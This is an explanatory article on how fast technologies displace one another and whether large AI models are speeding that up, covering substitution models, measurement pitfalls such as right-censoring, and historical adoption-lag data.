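# The Pace of Technology Displacement in the Era of Large AI Models

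## What a technology displacement cycle is

Technology displacement happens when people replace a technology they use with a newer one that does the same job. Inkjet printers displaced dot-matrix printers, and satellite navigation displaced paper maps. A displacement cycle is the period from a technology's arrival, through its peak use, to its replacement. Historians, economists and marketing researchers have long studied why some cycles are much faster than others. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004), a survey of that work, discusses the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's remark that inventions generally spread slowly and at widely different speeds.

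Developers now release better large AI models every few months. Some forecasters expect AI to shorten the life of older technologies across the economy, while others expect regulation, cost and habit to slow AI's adoption, as they did with earlier technologies.

### Invention, improvement, adoption and displacement

The change from film to digital cameras shows how displacement differs from invention. In 1975 Steven Sasson, an engineer at the film company Kodak, built the first portable digital camera, but it did not displace film cameras at the time. Kodak received a patent in 1978 and did not put the camera into production. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, this was largely because the device was not practical enough to sell.

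Adoption begins when people start to use a new technology. According to Fstoppers' *12 Weeks of Christmas*, digital cameras first sold in significant numbers in 1999, almost a quarter of a century after Sasson's prototype. But a photographer who bought one that year and kept a film camera for weddings had adopted the new technology without dropping the old one. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) treats substitution as two choices: users stop using the old technology and start using the new one. Much of the literature is less precise. Hall notes that economists use "diffusion" both for taking up a new technology and for replacing an older one, so a diffusion figure may include no displacement.

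Improvement is also distinct from displacement. *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (2025) reserves the term "new technology" for a break that changes both a product and the skills, resources and processes behind it. Refinement within the same framework leads only to renewal, in which people replace a device with a better one of the same kind. Someone who traded a five-megapixel digital camera for a ten-megapixel one in 2007 was renewing a device, not replacing film.

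Sources differ by about three years on when digital photography displaced film, even though the case is familiar and well recorded. Shipment figures from the camera makers' association, in the University of Tokyo's *From film to digital*, put the crossover at around 2002, after some 160 years of film. Fstoppers gives 2003, with film cameras nearly gone from sales by 2005. The George Eastman Museum, in Smarthistory's *Digital Photography (12 of 12)* (2017), says digital overtook film within 25 years of 1975, or by 2000 at the latest. The shipment and sales figures count new cameras, not photographs taken.

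### The stages of a cycle

A cycle begins when a successor becomes better or cheaper for the people who would use it. Adner and Kapoor separate performance "as developed" from performance "as used". An electric car may outperform a petrol car on the test track but still serve its owner badly where there are few charging stations. The old technology can also improve. Hall gives the standard example of sailing ships, whose productivity rose rapidly during the nineteenth century while they competed with steamships.

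Adner and Kapoor tested how much this matters on ten generations of the equipment that prints circuits on computer chips, introduced between 1972 and 2009. Each new generation outperformed the old, and customers knew about it and wanted higher performance. Yet some generations took over quickly, some slowly and some never did. They argue that the difference depended on how many obstacles the new generation's surroundings created and how much room for improvement the old one's surroundings left. When there are few obstacles and little room for improvement, replacement is quick, as with inkjet printers. When there are few obstacles and much room for improvement, the two technologies coexist for a long time, as hybrid and conventional car engines have. When there are many obstacles but little room for improvement, the old technology looks safe for years and then collapses, as paper maps did.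 When there are many obstacles and much room for improvement, the old technology holds out, as barcodes have against radio tags.

Next, users switch, though few do so in one step. The effort and expense of switching, especially the time spent learning, come at the start and can't be recovered, while the benefits arrive over years. Hall concludes that people therefore have a reason to wait and rarely return once they have switched. Many also keep both technologies for a time. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (Scialla, Patriarca and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population in which each person uses the old technology, the new one or both. A person adds the new technology after encountering it enough times within a limited learning period; otherwise, the count resets to zero. Someone who has both drops whichever gets too little use.

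These few rules reproduce all four of Adner and Kapoor's patterns, even though the simulation contains no prices, charging stations or improvement in either technology. Their explanation may still be right, but nobody can determine the cause of a fast replacement from the market share curve alone.

The old technology then declines, and its makers eventually withdraw it. Kodak discontinued Kodachrome, its best-known colour film, in 2009, according to The Independent Photographer. By then digital cameras were near their own turning point. PetaPixel's *The Rise and Crash of the Camera Industry in One Chart* (2024) reports that digital camera shipments peaked at around 120 million in 2010 and fell 94% by 2023 as smartphones took over everyday photography. Use probably fell less steeply than shipments because cameras last for years. Nearly half of Japanese households in a government survey still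 owned one in 2024. Declines can also partly reverse. PetaPixel's *Camera Shipments Increased for Consecutive Years for the First Time* (2026) reports that shipments rose in both 2024 and 2025, from a low of 7.87 million in 2023.

Recorded music has gone through the same stages. *Cyclical phenomena in technological change* (2020) traces the compact disc from 1983 to its peak in 2001 and near-extinction by 2018, a cycle of about 35 years. Paid downloads arrived in 2004 and peaked in 2012, taking eight years to peak compared with the disc's 18. Large AI models did not cause this difference, so a shorter cycle alone is not a sign of AI.

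### Some terms from AI

A large AI model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, set by training on very large amounts of data. The most familiar kind is the language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Post-training is all later training, including reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well on a task. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

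A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A composite capability score combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so people can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The frontier is the best capability that any model has reached by a given date.

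### Three levels of replacement

People who say that AI is speeding up displacement may have any of three things in mind.

One such cycle is the replacement of AI models by other AI models. The news site The Decoder, using Epoch AI's data, counted 17 changes of leader on the ECI since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for about a year. Users switch models more slowly than the top scores change. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 large language models across more than 108,000 scientific papers and found that use of the models released in 2023 peaked about 18 months after release. Publishing delays probably account for some of that lag, but scientists evidently kept using models long after they had lost the lead.

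Much of this turnover could also be called renewal rather than displacement, since one language model usually succeeds another within the same technical framework. *The technology life cycle* similarly distinguishes generations that evolve inside a paradigm from the rarer replacement of the paradigm itself. Replacing a model still causes problems. Trišović points out that when a provider withdraws a model, research software that depends on it breaks, and other scientists can no longer reproduce the results. Even if researchers switch to a successor model, its answers may not be comparable with the old ones.

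Displacement has a second meaning, in which large models replace older software and methods. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes AI as moving from a set of custom-built tools to a general technology from which people assemble applications. A social scientist who once paid assistants to sort documents into categories can now give the job to a language model. In an example from the law-review site Jotwell's account of work by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and the tool's spread among law firms is diffusion. (Hall uses "innovation" a little differently, for the first public use of a product.) Displacement comes later, when the firms cancel their subscriptions to the older research service.

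In its broadest sense, a technology displacement cycle is the replacement of older technology by AI across the whole economy. The available figures mostly measure adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of individuals used generative AI, which produces text or images, in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users did so daily. Neither paper's figures show what those firms and people stopped using.

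Suppose a law firm reviews contracts with a tool whose maker swaps in a better language model four times in a year. That year has four replacements if we count models, but at most one if we count tools, and only if the firm gave up its previous software that year. If the firm keeps the same staff, filing system and way of billing, a study of the wider economy may find no change. Firms could also spend years replacing older tools with existing models even if model development stopped tomorrow.

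The literature on substitution has a general explanation for this: the speed of a substitution reflects the imbalance between the two competitors and "is not a simple measure of the pace of technical advance", in a line reproduced in *Killer Technologies* (2019). A language model that beats last month's model by a few points may barely increase its advantage over a spreadsheet, which is what matters to the spreadsheet's user. Substitution also takes time because organisations have to adapt. Factories had to change their layout before they benefited from electricity, and Narayanan expects AI to require similar changes in firms and their business models. His slides for a World Bank conference cite one estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI and another that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

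*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the case for rapid diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and more capable systems might adapt themselves to each workplace, learn on the job and remove the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. It also presents the opposing case, that the right comparison is deep integration into the economy, not sign-ups. The sceptics are right about sign-ups, which show adoption but not displacement. The idea that AI could remove the obstacles to its own use is harder to dismiss, but it is a prediction about future systems, and frequent model releases are not evidence for it.

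Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that AI capability is growing faster, that models replace one another faster, and that older technology is being displaced faster.

### Four ways to speed up

"Faster" can also mean four different things. A level shift is a one-off jump, after which growth continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting move to a new, steady rate. In compounding acceleration, the rate keeps rising. A burst is a period of faster growth that ends because its cause is used up. The table gives invented yearly gains on a capability score that initially rises by 6 points a year.

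| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 6 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 44 |
| Slope change | 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 68 |
| Compounding acceleration | 6 | 6 | 14 | 19 | 25 | 33 | 103 |
| Burst | 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 52 |

At the end of year 3, the four rows are identical. A year later, the level shift and the compounding acceleration can be distinguished, but the slope change and the burst still match exactly. An observer could then tell those two apart only by knowing what caused the extra growth and how much of that cause remains. Real scores are also much noisier than these. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model, has a margin of error of about three points either way, which is half a year's growth at the old rate.

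The figures 6 and 14 are Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly rise in the ECI frontier for non-reasoning and reasoning models, respectively. Patterns can also occur together. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the arrival of reasoning models coincided with both a one-off jump and a steeper trend on three of the four measures it tried.

A reader can examine the claim that AI has sped up displacement by asking these questions in order. Which technology is replacing which, and does the evidence measure use, sales or test scores? How long did comparable replacements take before large AI models existed? Are models now replacing one another faster, and are they also replacing older tools faster? Has capability growth sped up too, and in which of the four patterns? Did the extra speed come from more computing power, more efficient training, reasoning methods and other post-training, or AI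 that helps to build AI? How long can that source of speed last?

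## How to measure the speed of a displacement

Comparing the speeds of displacements requires a rule for when each one begins and ends. *A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971) uses the takeover time, which is the time a new technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of the combined use of old and new. This leaves out the early period, when a new technology can be on sale for years with hardly any users, and the late period, when a few people still buy the old one, as they do with photographic film.

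### Takeover time

Fisher and Pry assumed that the newcomer's share grows at a percentage rate proportional to the share that the old technology still holds. Growth is therefore close to exponential at first and slows as fewer users remain to convert. If f is the newcomer's share, t the date and t₀ the date at which it reaches one half, then

f / (1 − f) = exp(2α(t − t₀))

The left side is the ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's, and α sets the speed. The ratio is 1/9 when the new technology has a 10% share and 9 when it has 90%, so it grows 81-fold between those points. The takeover time is therefore ln 81 / (2α) = ln 9 / α, or about 2.2 / α.

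Two observed shares are enough for an estimate. Suppose a new kind of accounting software has 5% of the market at the start of 2020 and 20% at the start of 2023. The ratio of new to old rises from 0.053 to 0.25, a factor of 4.75. The natural logarithm of 4.75 is 1.56, and dividing by three years gives 2α = 0.52, so α = 0.26. The takeover time is about 8.5 years, with the halfway point in the third quarter of 2025. Because early shares are small, an error of even one percentage point changes the estimate substantially. The takeover time would be 7.4 years if the true share in 2020 was 4%, and 9.7 years if it was 6%.

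The model fits many completed substitutions well. It predicts that the ratio of new to old will follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Peterka and Fleck (1978) reproduce 17 cases from Fisher and Pry that lie close to such a line, with takeover times from about 8 to 58 years. The main outlier is synthetic rubber, because of a drive to promote it during the Second World War. It makes sense to measure speed in shares because they follow a much smoother path than production totals. A recession, for example, can cut sales of both technologies without changing which one is gaining share. Peterka and Fleck also describe Marchetti's forecast, which used pre-1940 data to predict oil's share of US energy consumption up to 1970 to within one percent.

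Oil was already well established by 1940. Forecasts from the first year or two of a product's life are much less reliable. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2017) examined the early growth of 885 mobile handsets, 126 car models, 2,672 phone apps and 6,399 scientific fields. In each group, a power law fitted between 74% and 99% of the items better than an exponential or logistic curve did. Power-law growth is very fast at launch but later falls behind exponential growth. Suppose a product's share rises with the square of its age, from 1% at six months to 4% at one year. Its share at two years will be 16%, but a Fisher–Pry curve fitted to the first two figures would predict 41%. The paper studied individual products and fields, not the total share of a new technology, so it does not refute the older long-run fits, but it does suggest that takeover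 times extrapolated from early figures will often be too short.

Takeover time suits cases with two clearly distinct competing technologies, and it needs share data from well into the change. If there are more than two, researchers have to group them, as studies of steelmaking do when they count open-hearth and Bessemer furnaces together as the old technology. People who use both the old and the new technology are also hard to count. Scialla and colleagues treat them as a separate group in their simulation, but a survey that only records which technologies people use may find that 80% use the old one and 60% the new. Measuring shares of hours, tasks or purchases avoids this overlap, because those shares always add up to 100%.

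### Chains of generations

Many products come in series, and a third generation may arrive while people are still moving from the first to the second. Norton and Bass dealt with such chains in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations* (1987). They started from Bass's 1969 model of a single product, which Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*:

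dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

In the Bass diffusion model, p is the rate at which people adopt without regard to others, and q is the strength of imitation. Sales peak ln(q/p) / (p + q) years after launch, which is 6.2 years when p is 0.03 per year and q is 0.38 per year.

For two generations, let m₁ be the number of people who would eventually adopt the first, m₂ the number of extra people whom only the second attracts, and τ the time between the launches. The numbers of users, in the notation of Michalakelis, Varoutas and Sphicopoulos (2010), in *Innovation diffusion with generation substitution effects*, are

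N₁(t) = m₁F₁(t) × (1 − F₂(t − τ))

N₂(t) = (m₂ + m₁F₁(t)) × F₂(t − τ)

Suppose m₁ is 100 million and m₂ is 60 million, and that at some moment F₁ is 0.8 and F₂ is 0.25. The first generation would have had 80 million users on its own, but a quarter of them, 20 million, have moved to the second, which leaves 60 million. The second generation has those 20 million plus 15 million new users, so counting all 35 million as displacement would overstate it by three-quarters. A third generation works the same way. If it could attract 20 million extra people and F₃ is 0.1, it takes 3.5 million users from the second generation and adds 2 million new ones.

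Even the 20 million may be too high, because it may include people who never owned the first generation. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* points out that the original equations do not separate owners who switched to the second generation from people who would have bought the first but went straight to the second. The generalized version estimates the two groups separately.

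Norton and Bass's original model also assumes that p and q are the same for every generation. This makes it unsuitable for testing whether displacement is accelerating, because every generation in the model spreads equally fast. According to Michalakelis and colleagues, Islam and Meade tested the assumption of constant coefficients on European mobile phones and IBM mainframes and could reject it in most cases. An analyst therefore has to estimate p and q separately for each generation, using sales or user counts for that generation.

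Michalakelis and colleagues cite work by Pae and Lehmann, who found that after a longer gap between launches, the new generation starts more slowly but then grows faster. If companies shorten the gap, figures from the first few months after each launch could show a speed-up that disappears in later figures.

### Time to peak, lifespan and time at the top

Often the data cover only how much each technology was used, not where its users came from or where they went. Trišović defines two measures for this case. Let u(a) be a model's use at age a. Time to peak is the age a* at which u is highest. Lifespan is the length of the unbroken period around a* when u(a) is at least θ × u(a*), where θ is a set fraction, usually one half.

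Suppose 10 papers use a model in its year of release, and 60, 100, 70, 40 and 15 papers use it in the following years. Its time to peak is two years. If we draw straight lines between the yearly figures, use rises past 50 papers, half the peak, at age 0.8 and falls back below 50 at age 3.7, so the model's lifespan is 2.9 years. Because the threshold is relative to each model's own peak, the lifespans of specialist and popular models can be compared, but a model that peaks at ten papers counts as much in an average as one that peaks at ten thousand.

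Both measures need a usage record that runs well past the peak, and neither shows why use fell. A shorter time to peak does not necessarily mean faster obsolescence. In Jin and colleagues' model of handset use, the age at peak equals a handset's fitness (how readily people switch to it) multiplied by the timescale on which it becomes obsolete. If that timescale is ten months, a handset with a fitness of 2 peaks at 20 months and one with a fitness of 1 peaks at 10. A run of unattractive releases would therefore shorten the average time to peak without any change in how fast handsets become obsolete.

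Measuring a model's time at the top requires only release dates and scores. If a model takes the best score on date r, and the first model to beat it comes out on date s, its time at the top is s − r. Epoch AI found that the longest lead on the ECI since GPT-4's was held by OpenAI's o1 and lasted a little over three months. This measure suits questions about rivalry between developers, but it is a weak guide to displacement because a model can lose the top score without losing any users. A lead of a tenth of a point also counts as much as a lead of ten points, and many small leads are well within the margin of error.

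### More competitors, same progress

Suppose the frontier rises by 12 points a year. Three laboratories each release two models a year, at even intervals, and every release sets a record. With six records a year, a model stays at the top for two months on average, and each record beats the last by two points. Then three more laboratories join on the same schedule, and every release still sets a record. With twelve records a year, a model stays at the top for one month on average, and each record beats the last by one point. The average time at the top has halved, but the frontier still rises by 12 points a year.

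The yearly rise of the frontier equals the number of records per year multiplied by the average gain per record. The time a model spends at the top reflects only the number of records, so a better test of progress is how long the frontier takes to rise by a fixed amount. A rise of six points in six months is the same pace whether it comes from a few large gains or many small ones. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, which needs this check before it can be treated as evidence of faster progress.

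Real laboratories do not set a record with every release, and competition may itself speed up research. But there is good evidence that competition shortens product cycles. *The Impact of Competition on Technology Adoption* (Copeland and Shapiro, 2010) compares makers of IBM-compatible computers with Apple, which faced less competition on its own platform. The IBM-compatible makers adopted new technology more often and had shorter product cycles, and in the paper's model competition is the key driver of this difference. Since both groups worked in the same industry, a difference in the general pace of invention is unlikely to explain the gap.

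The rate of new releases can also stay steady during a displacement. In Jin and colleagues' handset data from 2006 to 2014, new handsets entered the market at a remarkably steady rate while smartphones replaced simpler phones, so the release rate alone would not have shown the largest change in the market.

### Lives that have not ended yet

A second false speed-up arises because, among recent technologies, only short lifespans have had time to end. Suppose five technologies arrive at the start of each year listed below and last 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, so the true average is always six years. At the start of 2026, an analyst averages only the lifespans that have ended.

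| Year of arrival | Years observed | Lifespans that have ended | Their average | Still in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 2017 | 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 2019 | 7 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2023 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The average seems to have fallen by two-thirds in nine years, although the actual pace of displacement has not changed. The cause is right-censoring, which means that observation stops before some of the technologies have peaked or been replaced. Including those technologies at their present age hardly helps, since the 2023 group would then average 2.8 years.

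One remedy is to give every group the same observation window. In each group, one technology in five had ended within three years of arrival, so the apparent trend disappears. But this method leaves out everything that happened to the older groups after their third year, and it can't detect a change among technologies that last longer than three years.

Survival analysis uses data from technologies still in use as well as those that have ended. At each age, the analyst calculates the share that survive among the technologies still in use and under observation. All 25 technologies reached age two, when five ended, so 80% survived. Sixteen were still under observation at age four, when four ended, so three-quarters of those survived, and overall survival fell to 60% (three-quarters of 80%). The same steps give 40% at age six, 20% at eight and zero at ten. These figures imply the correct average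 life of six years, whereas averaging only the 15 finished lives gives 4.7 years.

Pooling the groups like this assumes that lifespans have not changed, so a test for shortening has to compare the groups' survival at the same ages or include the year of arrival as a variable. Greenstein and Wade (1998) took the second approach in *The Product Life Cycle in the Commercial Mainframe Computer Market, 1968-1982*, estimating a mainframe's probability of leaving the market from its vintage, the degree of competition, and its maker's tendency to undercut its own older products, among other factors. Such a model can account for both censoring and the number of competitors.

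Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, then raised the minimum number of years a model had to be observable. Time to peak shortened by 27% for each later year of release with a two-year minimum, and by 18% with a four-year minimum. Trišović reasonably argues that an effect due to censoring would have collapsed towards zero. Still, about a third of the estimated rate depended on the models with the shortest records, and even with a minimum, the oldest models are observed for longer than the newest.

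### What counts as one technology

The people in Jin and colleagues' data kept a phone for less than two years on average. Over almost nine years they each went through several handsets, but the move to smartphones was a single change of technology, and nobody replaced mobile phones with another kind of device.

The same problem arises with AI. Imagine a company that began sorting customer emails with hand-written keyword rules in January 2018 and switched to a language model in January 2024. It moved to a new model version every six months, and in January 2025 it changed to another developer's family of models. Its staff read the emails in the same program throughout. By the end of 2025, each model version had lasted six months, the first model family one year, and the rule-based method six years. The email program was still in use after eight years. Someone who compared the rules' six years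 with a model version's six months would find a twelvefold acceleration only because they had compared a method with a version.

*An Analysis of Product Lifetimes in a Technologically Dynamic Industry* (Bayus, 1998) tested the common belief that product lifetimes were shrinking. It measured the time from introduction to withdrawal for desktop computer models launched between 1974 and 1992, and analyzed the data at several levels of the market. According to *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998), a summary by INFORMS, the society that published the study, firms were not systematically shortening the lifetimes of products within their own lines. Several generations were on sale at once, and some customers chose the older technology, perhaps because it was cheaper. A computer can also stay in use for years after its maker stops selling it, so the time to withdrawal does not measure how long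 people use it.

Trišović analyzes individual model releases because scientists choose a specific release with its own size and abilities. To check whether related models distorted the trend, Trišović kept only the earliest release from each family, which cut the sample from 57 models to 47. Time to peak still shortened by 26.9% a year, compared with 27.2% in the full sample. This is good evidence that a few large families did not produce the trend, but it does not show how long scientists stay with a family. Measuring that would require adding up the use of all its versions.

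## How fast technologies replaced one another before large AI models

Long before large AI models existed, some technologies replaced others very quickly and some very slowly, so a claim that AI has sped up replacement needs a baseline for the same kind of technology. For industrial materials and processes, the classic figures are the takeover times that Fisher and Pry estimated for 17 substitutions, eight of which are listed below.

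| New technology | Old technology | Takeover time (years) | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-hearth steel | Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 |
| Electric-arc specialty steel | Open-hearth specialty steel | 47 | 1947 |
| Synthetic tyre fibres | Natural tyre fibres | 17.5 | 1948 |
| Detergent (US) | Soap | 9 | 1951 |
| Synthetic rubber | Natural rubber | 58 | 1956 |
| Margarine | Butter | 56 | 1957 |
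| Basic oxygen steel | Open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 |
| Synthetic fibres | Natural fibres | 58 | 1969 |

Takeovers in Fisher and Pry's set show no sign of becoming shorter over time. Steelmakers moved to the basic oxygen furnace about four times as fast as their predecessors had moved to the open hearth, but synthetic fibres, which reached their halfway point a year later, were as slow as any substitution in the set. The longest estimates are also partly forecasts. Synthetic fibres passed one half in 1969 and, with a takeover time of 58 years, would not reach 90% until 1998. The set also leaves out failed substitutions, because Fisher and Pry chose ones that were succeeding.

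American farmers took some fifty years to adopt steam-powered threshing machines, even though the machines multiplied a farm worker's output more than a hundredfold. Tractors then spread slowly between 1910 and 1960. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, reproduces that slow spread without assuming any special barriers to adoption. Tractors kept improving, so it made sense to wait, and horses, which needed more labour, became unprofitable only when wages rose. The time a new technology takes to replace an old one can therefore depend as much on the cost of the old method as on the quality of the new one.

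### How soon technologies arrive

Evidence on adoption covers far more countries and technologies than evidence on displacement. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Few countries recorded when their first steamship or telephone arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates from how use grew afterward. In their model, use grows fastest just after a technology arrives and then settles into a steady trend. A country where growth is still slowing sharply must therefore have started later than one where it has already settled. For steam and motor ships, this method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. It produced usable dates for about two-thirds of the country-technology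 pairs. For most of the others, it dated adoption to more than ten years before the technology was invented.

The lags in the next table come from the 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, which has a slightly higher overall average of 47 years. The last column gives a rough calculation of the longest lag the data could contain. The records end in 2003, and Comin and Hobijn required more than ten yearly figures per country, so a country had to adopt a technology by about 1993 to enter the sample.

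| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | 99% of lags at or below | Longest possible lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 180 | about 205 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | 137 | about 170 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 56 | 115 | about 160 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 113 | about 115 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 102 | about 110 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 34 | 72 | about 90 |
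| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 19 | about 20 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 20 | about 20 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 11 | about 10 |

For the three newest technologies, the longest lags are almost exactly the maximum that the records can show, which is the right-censoring problem again. A country that got the internet in 1998 isn't in the sample, so the eight-year average describes early adopters. The fall from over 100 years for ships and railways to about 50 for the telephone and the car is much more reliable, because most of those lags were well below the maximum.

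Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years later reached countries an average of 4.3 years sooner after its invention, and that this rate was almost the same before and after 1950. They concluded that the acceleration began long before the digital revolution. The data on older technologies are enough to support that conclusion, though the similar rate after 1950 is weaker evidence than it looks. Comin and Hobijn also noted that such a trend can't continue forever. Extended from the internet's eight-year lag, it would reach zero for technologies invented in about 2002.

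In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, of 42 years. In Western countries, the lag shortened by about 0.8% for each year later that a technology was invented, compared with 1.1% elsewhere. At those rates, the lag in Western countries would be half as long for a technology invented about 90 years after another. In other countries, the same reduction would take about 65 years.

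Comin and Mestieri also separated when a technology arrives in a country from how heavily people then use it. Two equally rich countries could get their first telephones in the same year, yet one might end up with five times as many lines per person. Newer inventions have reached non-Western countries with a shorter delay, but the gap in use between those countries and Western ones has widened. On average, after allowing for income, non-Western countries used the technologies 47% as intensively as Western countries did. An AI product may similarly become available in 150 countries within a year but be hardly used in many of them.

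A technology can be heavily used without displacing another. As a check, Comin and Mestieri removed the years in which a technology's use was already well into decline in the leading country, as happened to the telegraph after the telephone. This changed the data for only six of the 25 technologies, so two centuries of adoption records contain few completed displacements.

Lags also differ greatly among technologies of similar age. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, added renewable energy, electric cars and mobile networks to the earlier data. Solar power had an average lag of 56 years from its invention in 1954. Electric cars had a lag of 37 years from a 1973 prototype, while personal computers, also dated to 1973, had a lag of 14 years. Invention dates are debatable (inventors built electric cars in the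 nineteenth century), but an earlier date would lengthen the lag.

Fink and colleagues also report that lags shortened by 0.9% with each later year of invention for technologies from before 1990, and by 5.7% for later ones. But the later group is weak evidence of a general acceleration because it consists only of the second, third and fourth generations of mobile networks. The data also count everyone within reach of a signal, including people without a phone.

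The older trend is a better baseline, and it already implies short arrival lags. If the internet's lag was six years, as Comin and Mestieri estimate, a decline of about 1% a year implies a lag of roughly four years for a technology invented in 2022. Rapid arrival of AI products around the world would therefore differ only modestly from the past, because most of the decline in lags happened before these products existed.

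### The belief that product lives were shrinking

Managers were complaining decades ago that product lives were getting shorter. In *Are Product Life Cycles Really Getting Shorter?* (1994), Bayus found little evidence for this and suggested that a growing number of launches had created the impression. A 1998 study of desktop computers also found no acceleration. INFORMS quotes Bayus as saying that observers each defined the "product" life cycle differently.

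More frequent launches can make products seem to go out of date faster, for the same reason that extra releases shorten an AI model's time at the top. If a company sells each printer for four years but starts launching one every year instead of every four, each printer still sells for as long as before. A customer who watches the advertisements, however, will think that printers go out of date four times as fast.

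The average life of a model can also fall because the mix of companies changes, even if no company shortens the lives of its own models. Bayus found that recent entrants to the computer industry tended to use existing technology and that their models had shorter lives than those of established firms. If established firms' models last four years and entrants' models last two, the average life is 3.8 years when entrants supply a tenth of the models and three years when they supply half.

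Bayus's consistent measurements contradicted the widely held belief that product turnover was getting faster, in an industry where that belief seemed especially plausible. But the results cover only that industry, and the data stop before most people had used the internet, so this evidence doesn't prove that product lives never shrink.

### Kurzweil's accelerating paradigm shifts

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that the rate of paradigm shifts, in which one basic method replaces another, was doubling about every ten years. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) supports the claim with a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The gaps between events shrink steadily toward the present, and the points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

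Critics, among them the biologist PZ Myers, objected that Kurzweil had picked the events. An even-handed author could produce the same line by accident, because people remember recent events in detail and distant ones in outline. If a historian lists one important event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10, the gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and change appears to accelerate steadily. A historian with the same habit in 1800 would have found the same acceleration towards 1800.

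Kurzweil responded by plotting 15 lists compiled by other people and institutions, which showed much the same pattern. This addresses the suspicion that he chose events to suit his theory, but not the problem of memory, which all 15 sources shared.

Kurzweil's better evidence was that the time from an invention to its use by a quarter of Americans fell from 35 years for the telephone to seven for the web. Comin and Hobijn also found that adoption lags shortened, using a sample that doesn't depend on which events people find memorable. But their average lag fell only about sixfold between the car (1885) and the internet (1983), and censoring probably exaggerates even that decline. A rate that doubled every ten years would have risen about 900-fold over the same period. Adoption lags are only one part of what Kurzweil meant by progress, but nothing else in the historical record examined here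 comes close to doubling every decade.

### Do new papers and patents displace old ones?

Research has its own form of displacement, when later scientists cite a new paper and stop citing the work it built on. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, measured this with the CD index. Take a paper and look at everything published in the next five years that cites the paper, its references or both. Let A be the number of later works that cite only the paper, B the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and C the number that cite only the references. Then

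CD = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

If A is 5, B is 3 and C is 2, the score is 0.2. A score of 1 means that everyone who cited the paper cited none of its predecessors, and −1 means that everyone cited both.

The average disruption score fell across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. For papers, the decline between 1945 and 2010 ranged from 92% in the social sciences to 100% in the physical sciences. For patents, the decline between 1980 and 2010 ranged from 79% in computers and communications to 92% in drugs and medicine. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total grew, so their share shrank.

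In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues disputed this result. If the database lists no references for a paper, B and C must both be zero, so the paper scores exactly 1 once it is cited. Such entries are more common among older works, and many are errors, because the original documents do have references. Suppose ordinary papers always average 0.05. If 10% of papers lack recorded references in an early year and only 1% do in a later year, the overall average falls from 0.145 to about 0.06, a 59% drop, without any change in how scientists cite one another. When Holst and colleagues removed these entries, most of the reported decline disappeared.

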